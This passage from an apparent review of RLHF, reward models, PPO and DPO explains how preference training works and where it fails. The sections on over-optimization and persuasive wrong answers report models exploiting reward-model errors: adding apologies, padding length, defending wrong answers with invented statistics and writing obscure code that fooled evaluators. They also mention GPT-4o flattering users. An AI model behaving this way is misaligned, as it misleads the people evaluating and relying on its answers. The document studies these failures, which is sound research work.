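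Some disagreement between evaluators reflects lasting differences between people. For *EuroExec* (2026), a test of language models on business decisions, evaluators ranked responses and scored them against a rubric and a checklist. Their rankings matched their own scores more closely than they matched other evaluators' judgments. Personal standards would produce this pattern, but a strong first impression of a response could also affect both its ranking and its scores.

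Groups of annotators differ too. In HelpSteer3-Preference, Scale AI's annotators tended to call one response clearly better, while annotators from Translated, the vendor for the multilingual data, hedged more. Wang and colleagues suggest that the vendors may train annotators differently, or that the multilingual prompts were easier and produced responses closer in quality. Because vendor, language and prompts all differed between the two groups, the data cannot show whether nationality or culture mattered.

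Ouyang and colleagues split their annotators into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models predicted the choices of annotators in the training groups with 72.4% accuracy and those of the group left out with 69.6%. The drop is small, but all five groups came from one team of about 40 people. Of the 19 who answered a survey, about three quarters were under 35, and 44% were Filipino or Bangladeshi. The result is therefore weak evidence of how well the reward models would predict the preferences of, say, older people in other countries.

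Developers can also keep the disagreement instead of averaging it away. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) released 31,250 human judgments of responses to open-ended requests, with 25 ratings for each rated response, so a developer can see whether an average of 3 means that everyone found a response mediocre or that half loved it and half hated it. NVIDIA's filters would remove many such divided responses. Removing them is sensible if the annotators made mistakes, but in creative writing it may discard the cases where taste matters most.

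### Confident and polished answers

Extra votes help only when annotators make different mistakes. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) found mistakes that many annotators share. One group of crowd workers marked errors in model outputs, and another rated the overall quality of the same outputs. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the rating most. Factual errors lowered it much less, although they are worse for many users.

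The researchers then gave the models hidden instructions to write cautiously or with authority, and checked a sample of the outputs themselves. The crowd workers missed factual errors in general, and missed more in assertive outputs. They reported more factual errors in cautious outputs than in ordinary ones, while the researchers found fewer. Because the researchers varied the tone deliberately, this is good evidence that a confident tone makes errors harder to spot, though the researchers knew what they were testing when they checked the outputs.

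Overall quality ratings also rose with assertiveness (a correlation of 0.68) and with the complexity of the language (0.53). These figures are harder to interpret, because people may also perceive a good answer as more assertive. If tone does raise ratings, a model trained on those ratings will learn to sound confident. Hosking and colleagues found that Llama 2, which Meta had trained with RLHF, was more assertive than other models at the same rated quality, but a single model is weak evidence.

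Evidence on length is mixed. Bansal and colleagues found that preferred and rejected responses had the same average length, 49.5 words, but they had capped responses at 128 tokens, which left little room for padding. The reward model trained on HelpSteer3's English data favored longer responses. It picked the better of two concise responses 84.6% of the time, but only 59.8% when the worse response was longer. For the reward model trained on the multilingual data, accuracy fell only from 84.7% to 78.3%.

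The order of the responses may also affect which one annotators prefer. HelpSteer2-Preference's annotators preferred the second response in 41.6% of tasks and the first in 36.5%, though this could be because stronger models wrote more of the second responses. Showing the responses in random order, as Cohere does, removes the problem with little effort.

### Breaking responses into claims

Much of the difficulty of comparing two long responses comes from holding both in mind at once. *DxHF* (Shi, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) presents an annotation screen that reduces this burden. GPT-4 splits each response into short claims, each with one piece of information. The screen fades claims that have little to do with the question and draws lines between similar claims in the two responses. The annotator can still read the full texts.

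In a trial, 160 participants each judged five pairs with DxHF and five with an ordinary side-by-side screen. They picked the response marked as better in HH-RLHF 66.3% of the time with DxHF and 61.6% without it. The gain rose to 6.4 points when the analysis left out people who were fully certain of their answers. DxHF added an average of 18 seconds per comparison.

Researchers could instead spend that time getting more people to judge each pair of responses. If annotators who are right 61.6% of the time made independent errors, the majority of three would be right about 67% of the time, roughly as often as one person using DxHF. Two more people reading both responses would normally take much longer than 18 seconds, so DxHF seems a good use of time for this kind of task. However, the trial used only ten conversations, and it counted answers as right when they matched labels from other annotators,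 who may have had the same biases.

DxHF's list of short claims strips out much of a response's style. It seems plausible that this makes people less trusting of a confident tone, but Shi and colleagues did not test that. Because of the lost style, they consider DxHF a poor fit for judging coherence, tone or style across a whole text, which rules out much creative writing. Some participants also found it distracting on simple questions and preferred to read the two responses as they were.

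## Reward models and reinforcement learning

During training, a model writes far more responses than annotators could compare. Developers therefore train a reward model on the comparisons annotators have made. It gives any response a numerical score, which developers use in place of an annotator's judgment.

### From comparisons to scores

Most reward models rest on a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952 for ranking items from paired comparisons. Every item has a positive strength, and the probability that A beats B is A's share of their combined strength. A reward model's score *r* can be negative, so the strength is *e* to the power *r*:

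$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}} = \sigma(r_A - r_B)$$

Dividing the top and bottom of the first fraction by its numerator gives the second. σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Training minimizes the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula gives to the annotator's actual choice:

$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$$

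Suppose the reward model gives response A a score of 1.2 and response B a score of 0.4. The difference is 0.8, so the predicted probability that the annotator prefers A is 0.69. If the annotator chose A, the loss is 0.37, and training widens the gap a little. If the annotator chose B, the loss is 1.17, and training pushes the scores in the opposite direction more than twice as strongly.

The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so adding 10 to every score doesn't change its result. To set a zero point, Ouyang and colleagues shifted the scores so that the annotators' demonstrations averaged 0. The formula also assumes that one number can describe how good a response is, so the score cannot show when annotators disagree.

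Ouyang and colleagues built the reward model by removing the SFT model's final layer, which produces token probabilities, and training the model to output a single number instead. They used a reward model with 6 billion parameters even for their largest policy, because training one with 175 billion could be unstable.

The basic loss treats slight and strong preferences alike. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes a variant from Llama 2 that subtracts a margin from the score difference, with a larger margin for stronger preferences. With a margin of 1, the loss in the example where A wins rises from 0.37 to 0.80, so training keeps pushing the two scores apart.

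### Picking the best of *n* samples

The simplest use of the scores is best-of-*n* selection. The model writes *n* responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user sees the one with the highest score. The model's weights stay the same, but generation takes *n* times as much compute per request.

Researchers measure how far this moves the output from the original model with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

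$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \text{average of } \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} \text{ over responses } y \text{ from } \pi$$

Here π is the new policy and π-ref is the reference model. The divergence is 0 if both models give every response the same probability, and it grows as the policy favors responses that the reference model rarely produces. For best-of-*n*, researchers use the formula log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, which gives 0.64 for 4 samples, 1.84 for 16 and 5.9 for 1,000. Best-of-*n* selection therefore stays fairly close to the original model even when *n* is large.

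### Reinforcement learning with PPO

Reinforcement learning changes the model so that a single response is likely to score well. InstructGPT used proximal policy optimization (PPO), in which the model writes a response to a prompt and the reward model scores it. Another network, the value function, predicts the score. If the response scores higher than predicted, PPO makes its tokens more probable, and if it scores lower, less probable. PPO also limits how much each update can change the model.

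For InstructGPT, training maximized this objective:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,y}\left[ r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi^{\text{RL}}(y \mid x)}{\pi^{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)} \right] + \gamma \, \mathbb{E}_{z}\left[ \log \pi^{\text{RL}}(z) \right]$$

𝔼 stands for an average. The first is over prompts *x* and the policy's own responses *y*, and the second is over documents *z* from the pretraining data.

The first term, *r*(*x*, *y*), is the reward model's score. The second is the KL penalty, which lowers the reward when the policy makes a response much more probable than the SFT model did. If a response has become 20 times as probable, the logarithm of that ratio is about 3.0. With β at 0.1, the penalty is 0.3, so a score of 1.2 becomes a reward of 0.9. Most of InstructGPT's comparisons were between responses from SFT models, so the reward model is most reliable on similar text, and the penalty keeps the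 policy's responses close to that text.

The last term, the pretraining mix, rewards the policy for still predicting ordinary documents well, so that it keeps abilities the reward model doesn't measure. The coefficient β sets the strength of the KL penalty, and γ sets the strength of the pretraining mix.

### InstructGPT's results

OpenAI trained InstructGPT's reward model on annotators' rankings of responses to about 33,000 prompts. PPO then used about 31,000 customer prompts, which needed no human labels because the reward model scored the responses. To save money, OpenAI had most of the comparisons labeled by only one person each.

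Annotators clearly preferred the versions of GPT-3 trained with PPO, followed by the SFT model, GPT-3 with worked examples in its prompt, and the original GPT-3. In direct comparisons between 175-billion-parameter models, they preferred InstructGPT to the original GPT-3 85% of the time (±3 points) and to GPT-3 with worked examples 71% of the time (±4). InstructGPT's win rate against the SFT model was slightly higher, at 73%, even though the SFT model ranked above GPT-3 with worked examples, so small differences between win rates from separate comparisons mean little.

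Annotators preferred the outputs of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. This gain came from demonstrations and feedback together. People who had supplied no training data preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the training annotators. This is consistent with the finding that the reward models were only slightly less accurate at predicting the preferences of annotators outside their training groups.

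Some of the improvement was in accuracy. On tasks where the answer should use only information in the prompt, InstructGPT's answers contained made-up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. It produced about 25% fewer toxic responses than GPT-3 when the prompt asked for respect, but this advantage disappeared without that request, and its output was more toxic than GPT-3's when the prompt asked for toxic text. Asked what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied that nobody could accurately predict the outcome. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that it hedged this way partly because they had told annotators to reward humility about uncertain claims.

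PPO without the pretraining mix made the model worse than GPT-3 on several public benchmarks, including the reading tests SQuAD and DROP, the sentence-completion test HellaSwag, and French-to-English translation. Adding the mix reduced the declines on all of them without making annotators like the model less. With the mix, the model beat GPT-3 on HellaSwag but remained behind on SQuAD, DROP and translation. Strengthening the KL penalty instead lowered the reward considerably and never fully restored performance on SQuAD and DROP.

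### Reward models in recent training

In 2022, RLHF was the main way to improve a model after SFT. Lambert now describes it as one of three stages, along with SFT and reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards, and says it mostly shapes style and preferences that are hard to quantify. Some developers leave it out. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) explains that a program could check the correctness of responses to every prompt in its reinforcement learning data, so a learned reward model would only have added noise. Verma says developers of reasoning models and agents often skip preference tuning too.

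*Rufus-Air* (2026) shows how training a general-purpose model can still include RLHF. Its developers started with the stages that had the most reliable rewards, such as mathematics and code, and left RLHF until last, because a policy can exploit a preference score more easily than an automated check. They used Skywork, a public reward model, and collected no new preference labels for the RLHF stage. They used GRPO instead of PPO. GRPO compares each response's score with the scores of other responses to the same prompt, so it needs no value function.

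RLHF raised the win rate on difficult open-ended prompts from 83.1% to 89.1% and on creative writing from 38.6% to 53.0%, while the other benchmarks the team tracked changed by at most 1.3 points. A model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged the comparisons behind those win rates, so they are weaker evidence than human preferences would be.

The results depended heavily on the choice of prompts. The team first tried prompts from HelpSteer3, which are more varied and complex than those it finally used, but the reward rose slowly and the model got worse at science and at following instructions. Prompts with many detailed constraints also failed, because the reward model's scores did not reliably reflect whether a response met them. The team settled on 75,815 mostly simpler prompts from HH-RLHF.

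### Over-optimization

A reward model approximates people's judgments imperfectly, and a policy trained against it tends to learn to exploit the errors. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to responses containing an apology. The policy learned to include apologies and kept doing so until training collapsed.

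*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a small example of how this happens. A model has three possible answers, with probabilities of 49%, 49% and 2% and true quality of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The reward is 0.6 times the quality plus 0.4 times a score for something irrelevant. If the irrelevant score is 1 for the third answer and 0 for the others, the rewards are 0.54, 0.36 and 0.64. The reward model ranks the two common answers correctly but puts the worst answer first.

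The policy that best trades off the reward against the KL penalty, as Lambert derives, is:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)} \, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) \, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

*Z*(*x*) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. A smaller β means a weaker penalty and so more optimization. Applying the formula to the three answers gives:

| | Best answer | Middle answer | Worst answer | Average reward | Average quality |
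|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 49% | 49% | 2% | 0.45 | 0.74 |
| β = 0.1 | 78% | 13% | 9% | 0.53 | 0.82 |
| β = 0.02 | 14% | 0% | 86% | 0.63 | 0.47 |

The reward rises throughout, but quality first improves and then falls well below its starting point.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this curve in language models. Human labels would have cost too much, so they used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as a substitute for people and called its scores the "gold" reward. It labeled 100,000 pairs of responses. The researchers trained smaller reward models on these labels, optimized policies against the smaller models, and tracked the gold reward *R*. With *d* as the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, they found:

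$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

In these formulas, α sets how quickly the gold reward rises at first, and β (unrelated to the KL coefficient) sets how strongly over-optimization reduces it. Best-of-*n* peaks at *d* = α/(2β). If α were 1 and β were 0.2, the peak would be at *d* = 2.5, or the best of about 1,400 samples. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*n* formula using results for up to 1,000 samples, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

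Larger reward models and more comparisons both gave better results. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models were barely better than chance. Using four times as much data helped substantially, but training on the same data four times did not. Larger policies gained less from the reward model but over-optimized by about the same amount.

Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in quality mainly to responses unlike any in the reward model's training data, for which its scores stop tracking quality. Random noise in the scores cannot easily explain the fall. If a score were the true quality plus independent noise of equal variance, both following a bell curve, half of any increase in the score would be real, and quality would keep rising. The type of error therefore matters. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a reward model that overrates every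 response by the same amount does no harm, since it still ranks them correctly.

How far a policy can safely go also depends on how much preference data the reward model learned from. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive an approximate limit on the gain:

$$\text{gain} \lesssim s \sqrt{2 \min\{K, \log(pM)\}}$$

*M* is the number of comparisons, *K* is the KL divergence that training allows, *s* is the standard deviation of quality across responses, and *p* is the fraction of the data relevant to a given prompt. Once *K* exceeds log(*pM*), further optimization cannot raise the limit and risks exploiting the reward model's errors. More data raises the limit very slowly. Even if all the data were relevant, doubling the comparisons from 30,000 to 60,000 would raise it by only about 3%.

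To test this, the researchers trained reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and recorded the best gold reward each could reach. For the smallest reward model, a curve based on the square root of log *M*, where *M* is the number of comparisons, explained 99.2% of the variation, while one based on the square root of *M* explained 80.3%. A curve based on log *M* explained 99.0%, so the exact formula is less certain than the steeply diminishing returns. The labels came from a 70-billion-parameter reward model, and the researchers selected or reweighted existing responses instead of training a policy. Results could differ with human judgments and full reinforcement learning.

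### Longer responses

Length is one of the easiest features for a policy to exploit. *Rufus-Air* reports that preferred responses were longer on average than rejected ones in the preference datasets it examined. The gap was small in HH-RLHF (79 tokens against 73), moderate in HelpSteer3 (439 against 373), and very large in Arena Human Preference (1,055 against 624), which comes from a public site where users compare models. People may not prefer length itself, since longer answers often contain more useful information. But a reward model trained on such data can learn to favor longer responses even when they are not better.

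Gao and colleagues found in other experiments with InstructGPT's setup that optimized policies wrote very long answers even when a short one would have been better. Wen and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Singhal and colleagues in which a model trained against Stack Exchange users' upvotes wrote longer responses of lower quality.

The *Rufus-Air* team subtracted a penalty from the positive scores of overlong responses, with larger penalties for longer responses. This addresses length directly, but a policy can still exploit other errors. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) tested a length correction in methods such as DPO, which train on preference pairs without a separate reward model. The correction did not reduce over-optimization and may have made it worse.

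### More persuasive wrong answers

RLHF might teach a model to make wrong answers look right, so that people approve of them. This is a greater worry than long or repetitive answers, which are easier to notice. The best-known evidence for it comes from Wen and colleagues' experiments, in which approval rose while correctness barely changed.

The experiment had three versions. Two used questions about long stories, each with a different reward model, and the third used programming problems. RLHF raised approval by 6.0 and 9.4 percentage points on the questions and by 14.3 on programming. On programming, evaluators made more mistakes judging the RLHF model's answers, even though they spent slightly longer on them and wrote slightly more tests.

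After RLHF, the question-answering model defended wrong answers with more consistent arguments and more believable invented evidence, such as statistics. The programming model wrote tangled code that used fewer helper functions and was harder to read, and some of its wrong programs passed every test the evaluators wrote. A model trained on actual correctness misled people far less often, so the flawed reward seems to have caused the problem, rather than reinforcement learning in general.

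Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious problems in the original paper's code. The training program cut the stories so short that about 86–88% of the questions could not be answered from the remaining text. The reward model did not receive the stories, so it could reward a convincing argument but could not check it. Neither the language model nor the reward model had the information it needed to learn correctness, which left persuasion as the main thing to learn.

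They then repeated the experiment with one of the two question-answering reward models. They gave both the policy and the reward model the full story, switched to a newer model that could fit it, and let the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and the reward no longer rose at the expense of correctness. When they shortened the stories again in the new setup, accuracy stayed near chance but did not fall as the reward rose, so the shortened stories alone do not explain the original result.

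Wen and colleagues told Chandna and colleagues that they had deliberately limited the information, since real evaluators often cannot read everything either. That is reasonable to study, but Wen and colleagues' paper presented the setup as ordinary RLHF and did not mention the shortened stories. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human evaluation, the other question-answering experiment or the programming experiment. The programming setup had a milder version of the problem, with about a third of the prompts cut short. Its limit on answer length may also have encouraged the dense code that confused evaluators.

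The experiments show that RLHF can make wrong answers more convincing when the reward model cannot check them. They are poor evidence of how often this happens in well-run training, and they probably overstate the size of the effect. A related failure occurred in a released product in April 2025, when an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o made it agree with users' grandiose claims.

### Remedies and their limits

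The KL penalty is the most common protection, and Lambert reports that most RLHF systems still used it in 2026. But Gao and colleagues found that, at any given KL divergence, policies trained with and without the penalty had the same gold reward. The penalty only kept the policy from moving further, much as stopping training early would. They warn that this result could depend on their training settings.

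Collecting new comparisons on the current policy's responses addresses the problem more directly, because it trains the reward model on the kinds of text the policy now produces. Under simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting training into *k* rounds, each with a new reward model, adds β*d* log *k* to the final gold reward. Each doubling of the number of rounds therefore adds the same amount, but requires twice as many rounds of human labeling. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) cites work by Wolf and colleagues that also found shrinking gains from repeated rounds.

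Developers can also train several reward models and trust a high score only when the models agree, or lower a response's score when that score is uncertain. Aouad and colleagues cite several papers in which such methods reduced over-optimization. In one of them, Eisenstein and colleagues (2023) conclude that groups of reward models "mitigate but do not eliminate" it. Reward models trained on the same comparisons are likely to share some errors, and checking whether the models agree will not catch those.

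A high reward does not prove quality, so the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends testing the final model with fresh human judgments and with prompts designed to expose failures. These tests catch excessive apologies or padding quite easily. They are less useful against persuasive errors if the evaluators have the same few minutes and limited information as the annotators. Giving evaluators the source material and enough time to check the answers against it costs more, but it tests whether the answers have actually improved.

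## Training directly on preference labels

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy on preference pairs without first training a reward model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) derives it from the same objective that RLHF uses.

### From the reward to the loss

RLHF maximizes the average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the reference model. As in the over-optimization example, the policy that does this best is:

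$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)} \, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) \, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

RLHF starts with the reward and searches for the policy. Rafailov and colleagues instead solved the formula for the reward, by dividing both sides by π-ref, taking logarithms and multiplying by β:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

A response's reward therefore depends on how much more probable the best policy makes it than the reference model does, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Nobody can compute that term in practice, because *Z*(*x*) is a sum over every possible response. But the Bradley–Terry formula for comparisons uses only the difference between two rewards. Both responses answer the same prompt, so the term cancels. Writing ρ* for each response's log-ratio, log(π*/π-ref), leaves:

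$$P(\text{chosen beats rejected}) = \sigma\left( \beta \, (\rho^*_{\text{chosen}} - \rho^*_{\text{rejected}}) \right)$$

The last step is to replace the unknown best policy with the policy in training, π-θ. Its log-ratio for a response is ρ = log(π-θ/π-ref), and DPO minimizes the negative logarithm of the probability of the annotators' choices:

$$\text{loss}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left( \beta \, (\rho_{\text{chosen}} - \rho_{\text{rejected}}) \right)$$

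This is the reward model's loss with β times the policy's own log-ratio in place of the score.

### What a training step changes

Suppose β is 0.1. Since training began, the log-probability of the chosen response has risen by 2 relative to the reference model, and the rejected response's has fallen by 3. The chosen response is now about 7 times as probable as before, and the rejected one about a twentieth as probable. The difference between the two log-probability changes is 5, and multiplying it by β gives 0.5. The policy implies a probability of 0.62 that an annotator prefers the chosen response, and the loss is about 0.47. The loss was 0.69 at the start, when the policy and the reference model were identical.

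The gradient raises the log-probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one. Both effects are weighted by β times the probability that the policy implies for the wrong choice. That probability is 0.38 in the example. It would be 0.62 if the two changes were swapped, and less than 0.01 if the difference were 50. Training thus concentrates on pairs that the policy still orders wrongly. Rafailov and colleagues found that without this weighting the model could degenerate.

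### Labels on single responses

DPO needs two responses to the same prompt. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, removed that requirement with a loss that needs only a good or bad label on one response. They named it after Kahneman and Tversky, the psychologists whose prospect theory describes how people judge gains and losses relative to a reference point. For one response, the loss is:

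$$\text{loss}_{\text{KTO}} = \begin{cases} \lambda_D \left[ 1 - \sigma(\beta (\rho - z_0)) \right] & \text{if the response is good} \\ \lambda_U \left[ 1 - \sigma(\beta (z_0 - \rho)) \right] & \text{if it is bad} \end{cases}$$

ρ is again the response's log-ratio, and *z*₀ is the reference point, an estimate of how far the policy has moved from the reference model overall. The weights λ set how much good and bad examples count. A good response lowers the loss only if its probability rises by more than this general drift, so the policy gains nothing by inflating everything at once.

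KTO doesn't need paired responses, so a developer can use records such as drafts that an editor accepted or rejected. The labels can also be unbalanced. With one good example for every ten bad ones, Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend weighting the good ones 10 to 15 times as heavily. When they discarded 90% of the good examples, a 7-billion-parameter Llama model trained with KTO still did better than one trained with DPO on all the pairs. In another test, they kept only one response per prompt, which cut the data by 72%. KTO's win rate against the SFT examples was 63.1% and DPO's was 60.0%, each with a margin of error of almost 4 points, so the two performed about equally well.

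KTO gives almost no weight to an example whose log-ratio is far from the reference point in either direction, whereas DPO gives the most weight to the pairs the model misranks most. This protects KTO from some mislabeled examples, but it can also prevent the model from learning from difficult examples that are labeled correctly.

The case for KTO is weaker when preference pairs are available. In *Beyond Pairwise*, Tang and Feng (2025) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with DPO and with KTO, then tested the resulting models on AlpacaEval 2, in which a model judge compares answers to 805 questions with GPT-4 Turbo's. The length-adjusted win rate was 41.2% for DPO and 32.6% for KTO.

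### Training on whole rankings

InstructGPT's reward model learned from rankings split into pairs. Tang and Feng instead derived losses that use a ranking directly. One of them extends the Bradley–Terry formula to more than two responses. If an annotator picks the best two of five, in order, the probability of that result is:

$$P(A \text{ first}, B \text{ second}) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B} + e^{r_C} + e^{r_D} + e^{r_E}} \times \frac{e^{r_B}}{e^{r_B} + e^{r_C} + e^{r_D} + e^{r_E}}$$

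Replacing each reward with β times the policy's log-ratio gives a loss, as in DPO. A second version, based on the Mallows-RMJ ranking model, assumes that choices depend only on the order of the responses, not on the size of the gaps between them.

In the experiment, Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote five responses to each of about 64,000 prompts, and a reward model ranked them. The table also gives win rates on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 technical prompts.

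| Training data and loss | AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length | AlpacaEval 2, unadjusted | Arena-Hard | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on the best and worst responses | 41.2% | 40.2% | 32.6% | 1.5 hours |
| DPO on all pairs implied by the top two | 33.0% | 38.5% | 29.6% | 11.5 hours |
| Top two, extended Bradley–Terry | 40.1% | 47.7% | 35.8% | 3.5 hours |
| Top two, Mallows-RMJ | 42.0% | 53.0% | 37.2% | 3.5 hours |

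Splitting the rankings into pairs took by far the longest and gave the worst results. Picking the top two of five responses produces seven pairs, and many of them are probably between responses of similar quality, where the label is least reliable.

The advantage over ordinary DPO is less certain. Most of the gain on AlpacaEval 2 disappears after adjusting for length. When GPT-5-mini judged the Arena-Hard answers instead of GPT-4.1-mini, the Mallows-RMJ model scored 25.8% and the DPO model 25.9%. The rankings also came from a reward model, which orders five responses more consistently than a tired annotator would. A team that already has human rankings could reasonably start with the best and worst responses, which is the cheapest option.

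### DPO compared with PPO

Both methods can use the same human labels, so choosing DPO saves computing and engineering rather than annotation.

| | DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Models in use while training the policy | Policy and reference model | Policy, reference model, reward model and value function |
| Responses | Collected beforehand | Generated throughout training |
| Prompts without labels | Not used | Used, with scores from the reward model |

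Generating responses is usually the slowest part of PPO training. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) puts PPO's training cost at four to eight times DPO's, though the ratio depends on the models and the length of the responses.

Early results favored DPO on quality too. Rafailov and colleagues trained models to summarize Reddit posts, and GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to human-written ones 61% of the time, against 57% for PPO's. People preferred DPO's summaries over PPO's 58% of the time. However, PPO has many settings and is easy to beat when poorly tuned. Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) tuned it more carefully in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, using larger batches and a slowly updated reference model among other changes. Their version of PPO beat DPO on every dialogue and programming task they tried.

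Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, ran a more closely matched comparison. They trained the same 13-billion-parameter model with each method on five preference datasets and averaged the scores on 11 benchmarks. PPO scored 0.7 points higher than DPO overall. It was 2.9 points higher on coding and 2.3 higher on safety, 2.5 lower on truthfulness, and level on following instructions. For open-ended work, this is a small gain for a method that needs several times as much computing.

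### Does the data or the algorithm matter more?

Ivison and colleagues also trained with DPO on each of 14 datasets. The average score ranged from 51.5 to 61.0, compared with 56.8 before preference training, so the choice of data mattered far more than the choice between DPO and PPO. Dataset size explained little of the range. HelpSteer, with 9,270 pairs, gave 58.0, and HH-RLHF, with 158,530, gave 58.1. The worst dataset came from public votes on Chatbot Arena, and training on it cut the safety score from 91.8 to 58.1.

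Later studies of DPO data support the same conclusion. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) describes a filtered mixture of public datasets that outperformed larger individual datasets. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) finds that results depend mainly on the quality of the chosen responses and much less on that of the rejected ones. This suggests having annotators focus on finding or editing a very good response rather than finding a worse one to pair with it.

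Changing the loss has achieved less. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) compared DPO with 19 variants on school math problems, training a model with 1.5 billion parameters five times with each method. No variant was significantly better than DPO after a correction for the number of tests, but the best was 4.1 points ahead, so five runs each may have been too few to detect a useful gain. The rankings also changed with model size. SimPO, which drops the reference model and adjusts for length, was the worst of the main methods at 1.5 billion parameters and the best at 7 billion. *Gradient-Aligned Pair Selection for Personalized Preference Optimization* (2026) reports a similar result for writing product reviews, a task without the checkable answers of math. Four alternatives, including KTO, did not consistently beat DPO there.

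### Fresh responses

Standard DPO uses responses collected before training. As the policy changes, those responses become less like its own, and the labels provide less information about its current mistakes. Developers can instead sample new responses from the current policy, label them and continue training.

In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared offline and online training on requests that users had sent to ChatGPT. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and varied how often the copy that generated responses received the policy's latest weights. A reward model scored the responses, and the highest- and lowest-scoring responses to each request formed a preference pair.

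| Method | AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 27.3% | 27.8% |
| DPO, responses collected beforehand | 53.2% | 38.2% |
| DPO, weights updated every 10 steps | 81.6% | 43.0% |
| DPO, weights updated every step | 83.1% | 50.4% |
| GRPO | 75.2% | 54.3% |

GPT-4 judged the first column and GPT-4o the second. Fresh responses helped much more than switching from DPO to GRPO. Updating every 10 steps produced most of the gain on AlpacaEval 2 but less than half of it on Arena-Hard. Less frequent updates are easier to run because many machines can generate responses in parallel while training continues.

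Which model wrote the responses also matters. In *CroCo* (2026), DPO on EuroLLM-9B's own responses improved it in 10 of 14 settings, while DPO on another model's responses gained at most 1.7 points and often nothing.

People cannot label the new responses every few training steps, so Lanchantin and colleagues used a reward model, the component DPO was meant to remove. This reintroduced the reward model's errors, and responses grew longer during training. *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (2026) argues that the separate reward model is part of the reason for the gains. Trained under the same settings, it predicted preferences more accurately than the reward implied by a DPO policy.

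Old responses may still be good enough for training if they resemble the policy's own. Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh (2025), in *Humanline*, found that fresh data gave win rates 1.3 to 1.6 times as high as old data did. They closed that gap by regularly updating the reference model and limiting the influence of tokens whose probability had changed greatly, and training ran up to six times faster. This worked only when the initial model already gave the old responses a fairly high probability. For a team with a fixed set of human labels, checking that probability is much cheaper than collecting a new set.

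### When the chosen response becomes less likely

DPO's loss depends only on the gap between the two log-ratios. In the earlier example, the log-ratio rose by 2 for the chosen response and fell by 3 for the rejected one. If both had fallen, by 3 and 8 respectively, the gap would still be 5 and the loss would still be 0.47, but the chosen response would be a twentieth as probable as before. The lost probability has to go to other responses, which may include ones that no annotator has seen.

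Xu and colleagues give an extreme case with three possible responses. The reference model gives the first two a probability of 0.5 each and never produces the third. An annotator prefers the first to the second. A policy that gives the three responses probabilities of 0.1, 0 and 0.9 minimizes DPO's loss, even though it mostly produces a response that nobody judged. PPO would avoid this because it applies the KL penalty to the responses the policy generates.

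Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, showed that training real models on preference labels can make the preferred answer less likely, even with a single prompt and one-word answers. Training a small model to prefer "No" to "Never" cut the probability of "No" from 0.85 to 0.01 and raised that of "Yes". The model represents the two negative words similarly, so raising the probability of one and lowering the other's cancels much of what they share, including the negative meaning. They also trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on pairs meant to teach it to refuse unsafe requests, and its refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%.

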